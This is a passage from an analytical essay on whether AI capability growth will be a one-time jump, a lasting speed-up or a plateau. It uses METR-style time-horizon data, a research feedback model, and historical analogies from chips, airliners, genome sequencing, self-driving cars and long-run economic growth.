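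The feedback model shows what would happen next. Suppose that each doubling of ability still takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, and that extra staff and chips make research 1.5 times faster every year. The two cancel out, so ability doubles once a year. Kwa estimates that tripling compute each year would, on its own, raise the research input about 1.6-fold, which is close to the 1.5 assumed here. Now suppose that AI also doubles the speed of research. The table gives the number of doublings a year, depending on how AI's contribution changes after that.

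| Years later | Help stays at twofold | Help grows 1.25-fold per doubling | Help grows 1.6-fold per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 28 |

If AI's help stays at twofold, the pace drifts back towards one doubling a year, because faster research reaches the harder problems sooner. Ability ends up about 1.7 doublings ahead of the old trend, which makes this a level shift, even though AI permanently does half the work. If the help grows more slowly than the difficulty, the pace settles at about 2.2 doublings a year, a slope change that lasts as long as staff and chips keep growing. If the help grows faster than the difficulty, ability grows superexponentially, and the formula reaches infinity after about three and a half years.

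All three columns start from METR's factor of two, so that figure can't be used to distinguish them. Repeating the study a year later might help. With an interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8, the repeat could probably distinguish a pace of 3.6 from the other two, but not a pace of 1.5 from one of 2.1.

The unreleased models of summer and autumn kept to the faster trend, which is some evidence against a one-time jump. They made a lasting change look more plausible to METR than it had when Mythos Preview was the only example. But a few months of models are too few to distinguish the first column from the second, and some of Anthropic's gain may come from hiring or from catching up with its rivals. The public frontier on the ECI has barely sped up since 2025, which counts against the view that a loop is under way across the industry, though the index leaves out the unreleased models.

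The most useful new data would be a company's pace of progress alongside its staff numbers and its compute for experiments. If progress speeds up while staff and compute grow at their usual rates, AI's contribution must be rising. Faster progress is little evidence that AI is speeding up its own development if staff and compute are also growing faster. METR has seen such figures for Anthropic, but they aren't public, and there is no comparable study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

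Repeating the fixed-task pilot with each new generation of models would come close to measuring s. If the generation after Fable 5 and the one after that each brought another gain of 1.8, the gains would be hard to explain as a one-time saving. If they shrank to 1.3 and then 1.1, that would suggest that the easy savings had already been made. The tasks would have to include deciding which experiment to run, because if AI only makes scripts run faster, the time people take to choose the next idea will eventually limit progress.

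## What past technologies suggest about jumps and plateaus

A few months of data from inside AI companies aren't enough to distinguish a one-time gain from a feedback loop. Older technologies are further along in their development, so their histories can show how often progress jumps and what has made it speed up or stop.

### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) collects sudden leaps in past technologies. The team gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes (AI Impacts, 2019). They then found data for 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators.

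It measured each leap in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, and five years later a new machine reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the machine is 95 years early. The team called a leap large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the new point was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

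Ten events produced a large, robust leap in at least one trend, and 12 of the 38 trends (32%) contained such a leap. Nuclear weapons are the most extreme example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful, some 7,000 years ahead of the trend.

Another leap came in 1919, when two British airmen made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. They averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, which was 351 years ahead of the trend in how fast a military load could cross the ocean. But aircraft had been improving gradually since 1903. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first non-stop crossing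 therefore added years of steady gains to the record all at once.

The size of a leap also depends on what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message that would have taken over a week by ship. For short messages, that was more than 2,000 years of progress at the previous rate. A message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

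AI Impacts searched specifically for leaps, so 32% is closer to an upper limit than to a normal rate. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid this problem by starting with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with leaps in mind. Its author judged that 12 of them had made a big leap and guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives a technology roughly a one in ten chance of ever making a large, robust leap. The judgements came mostly from reading Wikipedia articles, and a reader objected that a broad category such as robotics is much more likely to contain a leap than a narrow one such as condoms.

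### What the base rate means for AI

Both studies estimate a rate of about 0.1% a year, or one large, robust leap per trend every thousand years. At that rate, most claims of such a leap will be false unless false alarms are very rare. Suppose noise or bad data makes a trend appear to leap once every 50 years. Over a thousand years there will be one real leap and about 20 false ones, so before anyone checks it, a new claim has about a 1 in 21 chance of being right.

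The AI gains of 2026 are much smaller than the leaps in these studies. Claude Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of Anthropic's old trend, while AI Impacts counts only leaps of at least ten years. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best time horizon grew about 600-fold, from 4 minutes to 40 hours. That growth took 42 months. It would have taken about 65 at METR's original doubling time of seven months, so AI is about two years ahead of METR's old trend.

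A low rate of leaps is no evidence that AI will have modest effects, because AI Impacts counts only leaps worth at least ten years of progress, which is an enormous amount in a field that moves this fast. Suppose a single new model raised the time horizon from one hour to 80,000 hours, roughly a human career. That would be 16 doublings, or nine and a half years of progress at the original pace, so AI Impacts would not count it.

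A reader of *A prior for technological discontinuities* made the related objection that, with enough hindsight and archives, almost anything looks continuous to somebody, including the Industrial Revolution. For example, European ships grew steadily for centuries, but the Aztecs did not experience the ships' arrival as a steady trend.

Most people in the AI debate are arguing about lasting changes of pace, which have been much more common than large leaps. Grace found that 15 of 38 trends changed pace sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a leap. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a leap makes further fast progress more likely.

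How long a faster pace of progress lasts varies widely. The brightness of the strongest artificial lights grew by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years. The Egyptians raised the record for the tallest structure from 13 metres to 146.5 metres in about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. Neither case gives a useful estimate of how long AI's faster pace will last, so it makes more sense to look at why progress in particular technologies kept its pace or slowed.

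### Moore's law

People who expect AI to keep improving exponentially often point to computer chips. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, almost exactly Moore's revised rate.

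Engineers kept chips improving by replacing each method as it reached its limits, as the theory of stacked S-curves describes. The MOSFET, the type of transistor in nearly all modern chips, was worse than its predecessor for its first few years, but engineers could make it much smaller. Clock speeds, which had risen with each generation of chips, leveled off around 2005 because heat made further increases impractical. Chipmakers put several processors on each chip instead.

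Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That is an average increase of about 12% per doubling, over 25 doublings. They found the same pattern of rising effort and falling research productivity in every industry they examined.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that it seems unsurprising for the next doubling of chip density to take more people, since chips had already become some 32 million times as dense. On this view, exponential growth was never normal, and the puzzle is why so little extra effort sustained it.

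Like the chip industry, AI has had a succession of methods, from pretraining to RL, and a growing research effort. But its inputs are growing far faster. The chip industry took about half a century to increase its research effort 18-fold, or 6% a year. The compute used for the largest AI training runs has been growing fivefold a year, a rate that produces an 18-fold increase in less than two years. One input is people and the other is computing power, but an industry can't sustain fivefold annual growth in any input for long, whereas it can sustain 6% for generations.

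Moore's law shows that exponential growth can continue after many of the methods behind it stop delivering gains. But it gives little reason to expect AI to keep its present pace once compute grows more slowly, unless AI itself does the extra research needed.

### Passenger aircraft

Air travel is the usual example of a plateau. The Boeing 707, a mainstay of the 1960s, cruised at 525 knots, according to MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*. Airliners in 2009 cruised at 480 to 510 knots. Airlines have also lengthened their scheduled flight times. Slate found in 2011 that a flight from Washington to Miami took 45 minutes longer than in 1973.

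Physics and economics both limited how fast aircraft flew. Drag rises roughly with the square of speed, so flying 10% faster takes about 21% more fuel. The same increase in speed also saves less time when an aircraft is already fast. On a flight of 3,000 nautical miles, going from 250 knots to 300 saves two hours, while going from 500 to 550 saves 33 minutes. Newer jet engines added another reason not to fly faster, because they use less fuel but work best at slightly lower speeds.

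Concorde showed that the plateau in airliner speed was not a strict technical limit. It carried passengers across the Atlantic at just over twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it served a small, expensive market, many countries banned supersonic flights over land because of the noise, and airlines never replaced it with another supersonic plane.

A trend that has recently sped up can still level off. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, set an airspeed record that the old trend would not have reached for another 19 years. AI Impacts found that the record went from rising by 16 miles per hour a year to rising by 129. It stopped rising in 1976. An observer in the late 1950s would have had good evidence that progress had sped up, and no sign of a plateau in the record itself.

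For AI to level off in the same way, each further gain would have to cost more and be worth less. Ord's figures suggest that cost rises steeply for tasks at the edge of an agent's ability, but it is much less clear that value falls. Cutting half an hour from a flight is a minor convenience, whereas an agent that can finish a month-long project may be worth more than four times as much as one limited to week-long projects, because nobody has to divide up the work. As long as customers pay more for the best models, as they did in 2026, the second condition is not met.

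An AI plateau of this kind might also leave plenty of room for progress in other ways. Airliners became cheaper to run after they stopped getting faster. AI companies could stop training more capable models and still make existing ones cheap enough to use for almost everything.

### DNA sequencing

The cost of reading a human genome better fits the claim of a sudden break. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked it since 2001. The costs below are from *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio.

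| Period | Cost at the start | Cost at the end | Fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 13-fold | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 920-fold | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 | $562 | 14-fold | 34 months |

For six years, the cost of sequencing a genome fell slightly faster than Moore's law. It then fell four times as fast for four years, halving every five months, and afterwards more slowly than Moore's law. If it had kept halving every five months, it would have reached one dollar by January 2017. In February 2017 it was $1,176.

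NHGRI attributes the 2008 break to a change of method. Older machines read at most a few hundred fragments of DNA at a time, while the new ones could eventually read billions in parallel. Part of the fall also reflects an easier task, because the figures from January 2008 onward assume that a finished human genome is available as a guide. Sequencing a new genome then only requires finding where it differs.

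Once the new method was established, its largest gains were over. Competition also weakened as Illumina came to dominate the market, which many analysts blame for the slow decline in prices. New rivals entered in 2022. Illumina (2025) gave a price of around $200, and Future Timeline (2026) reported in February that Element Biosciences had launched a benchtop machine meant to cut the cost to $100.

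These are manufacturers' figures and may leave out costs that NHGRI includes. Without adjusting for that, the cost halved about every 26 months as it fell from $562 to $200, which is close to Moore's law. synthesis.cc's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025) finds that the amount of DNA one person can sequence in a day has recently grown much faster than Moore's law, because new machines need only about an hour of human work to start. So the slowdown was not permanent, but costs are still not falling as fast as they did before it.

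Reasoning models look like a similar change of method. If most of the gains since 2024 came from rapidly expanding RL, we should expect progress to slow as it did in sequencing, though at a much higher level. Sequencing is a poor guide to when that will happen, because its four years of rapid gains reflected the machines and market of that time. One firm dominated sequencing, while AI has several companies within months of one another.

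Sequencing also had no way to speed up its own development, because cheaper genomes don't help engineers design the next sequencing machine. A better AI model can help build its successor, and this feedback, if strong enough, is the main reason to expect AI's fast period to last longer.

Cheap sequencing was also slow to transform medicine. NHGRI's cost figures exclude interpreting the genome, which still takes human experts and is often the most expensive part. The 900-fold fall in sequencing costs therefore lowered the price of a diagnosis by much less. AI gains on checkable tasks could have similarly limited effects in jobs that consist mostly of other work.

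### Self-driving cars

In 2005, a car from Stanford University drove itself 132 miles through the Nevada desert to win a race organised by the Pentagon's research agency. Google began its own project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, when Tesla still had no robotaxis.

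Deployment was fast once it began in earnest. Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, doubling about every seven months, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities with Waymo service in September. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June. The company's data show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

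Those crash rates help explain the wait. At 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers go about 265,000 miles between crashes that hurt someone. Finishing one 132-mile course shows that a car can go about a two-thousandth of that distance. To match human drivers, the distance a car could drive safely had to double 11 times. At one doubling every 16 months, that would have taken almost 15 years, roughly the time from the desert race to the service in Phoenix. Actual progress was surely less regular, but even steady exponential improvement can leave a long gap between an impressive demonstration and a usable product.

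The analogy fits AI agents best where mistakes do serious harm and can't be undone, such as moving a bank's money or prescribing drugs. It fits programming less well, because a programmer can test an agent's code and discard it if it fails, whereas a car crash can't be undone. AI research is similar to programming in this respect, since most failed experiments waste only time and computing power.

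Software is also faster to distribute. Waymo has to buy cars, map streets and get permission in each new city, but an AI company can offer a new model to customers everywhere on the same day. Delays in software should therefore be shorter on average. Driverless cars also show that a missed forecast doesn't prove a technology has failed, since people who gave up on them in 2020 were wrong about the next six years.

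### World output over thousands of years

Technologies such as these rose and levelled off while the world economy kept growing. Some researchers have therefore looked for a pattern in total output, which would include the effects of all technologies.

In 2000, Robin Hanson described the history of economic growth as a sequence of modes, each exponential and much faster than the last. By his estimates, output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years in the farming era, and every 15 years in the industrial era. The shift to farming made growth about 250 times as fast, and the shift to industry made it about 60 times as fast again. Another speedup in that range would cut the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months.

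In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, instead fitted a single accelerating curve to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE, allowing for random shocks. Growth in his model is superexponential, and in the central estimate output becomes infinite in about 2047. Roodman did not expect this to happen, and took it as a sign that the model left something out, such as natural resources, and that the world economy may be less stable than a century of steady growth suggests.

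Both patterns depend on very poor early data. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, so researchers estimate it by multiplying a rough guess at the population by an assumed income close to subsistence. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that such figures can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly before the Industrial Revolution. They also can't show whether Hanson's steps or Roodman's curve describes growth better.

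Growth since about 1960 is a more serious problem for a smoothly accelerating curve. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and about 3% more recently, so the doubling time has lengthened from 14 years to 23. Population shows the change even more clearly. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a hyperbola that fitted past estimates of world population well and became infinite on 13 November 2026. Their formula gives almost 27 billion people for 2020, when the real figure was under 8 billion.

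Ships are a smaller example of the same failure. Grace found that the size of British warships followed something like a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the late 1860s. Roughly a decade earlier, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the Great Eastern, which was about five times as heavy as any previous ship. It lost money for years, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades.

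The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the long acceleration in 1993. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. The loop broke when richer families began having fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more inventors. AI could in principle restore the loop, because a richer economy can buy more chips, and if AI can do research, more chips mean more researchers. This argument applies the feedback model of AI research to the whole economy.

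The long record shows that growth of 2% or 3% a year is not fixed. The rate has changed by a factor of 60 or more before, which is evidence against the view that a break in economic history is impossible. But there have been only two such changes, too few to predict the size or date of a third. Early estimates are also centuries apart, so a change that took 50 years would look instantaneous. Even the Industrial Revolution took time to show up in growth rates. By modern estimates, Britain's output was growing by only about 1% a year in the 1780s. These figures can't be used to predict whether AI time horizons will keep doubling every few months in 2027.

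### How to test an analogy

The better way to compare AI with a past technology is to identify what made that technology's progress level off or continue, and then look for the same mechanism in AI. Instead, people usually choose an analogy because they like how it ended, such as airliners if they expect a plateau or chips if they don't.

People sometimes cite nuclear weapons as a precedent for a sudden leap in AI. Grace lists several features that might explain why explosives improved so abruptly, including a huge investment and a threshold. The investment is a poor parallel, because spending on AI is already so high that a secret or sudden surge could not multiply it in the same way. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars and was presumably a sharp increase on earlier spending. The large cloud companies expected to invest almost $700 billion in 2026 alone, more than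 20 times as much even after adjusting for inflation.

The threshold for a nuclear chain reaction is a closer match to AI research. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. If each atom splits fewer than one other on average, the reaction dies out, and if it splits more than one, the reaction grows exponentially. AI research has a similar threshold, because progress speeds up by itself only if each improvement helps research more than the next improvement requires.

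But AI development is far slower than a nuclear chain reaction. One generation of the reaction takes about ten billionths of a second, so the whole explosion is over before anyone can respond. A generation of AI models takes months to develop and needs chips, electricity and staff. If AI research crossed its threshold, the companies involved could measure the speed-up from one generation to the next. The nuclear analogy is therefore a reason to watch for a threshold, but not to expect AI to cross it without warning.
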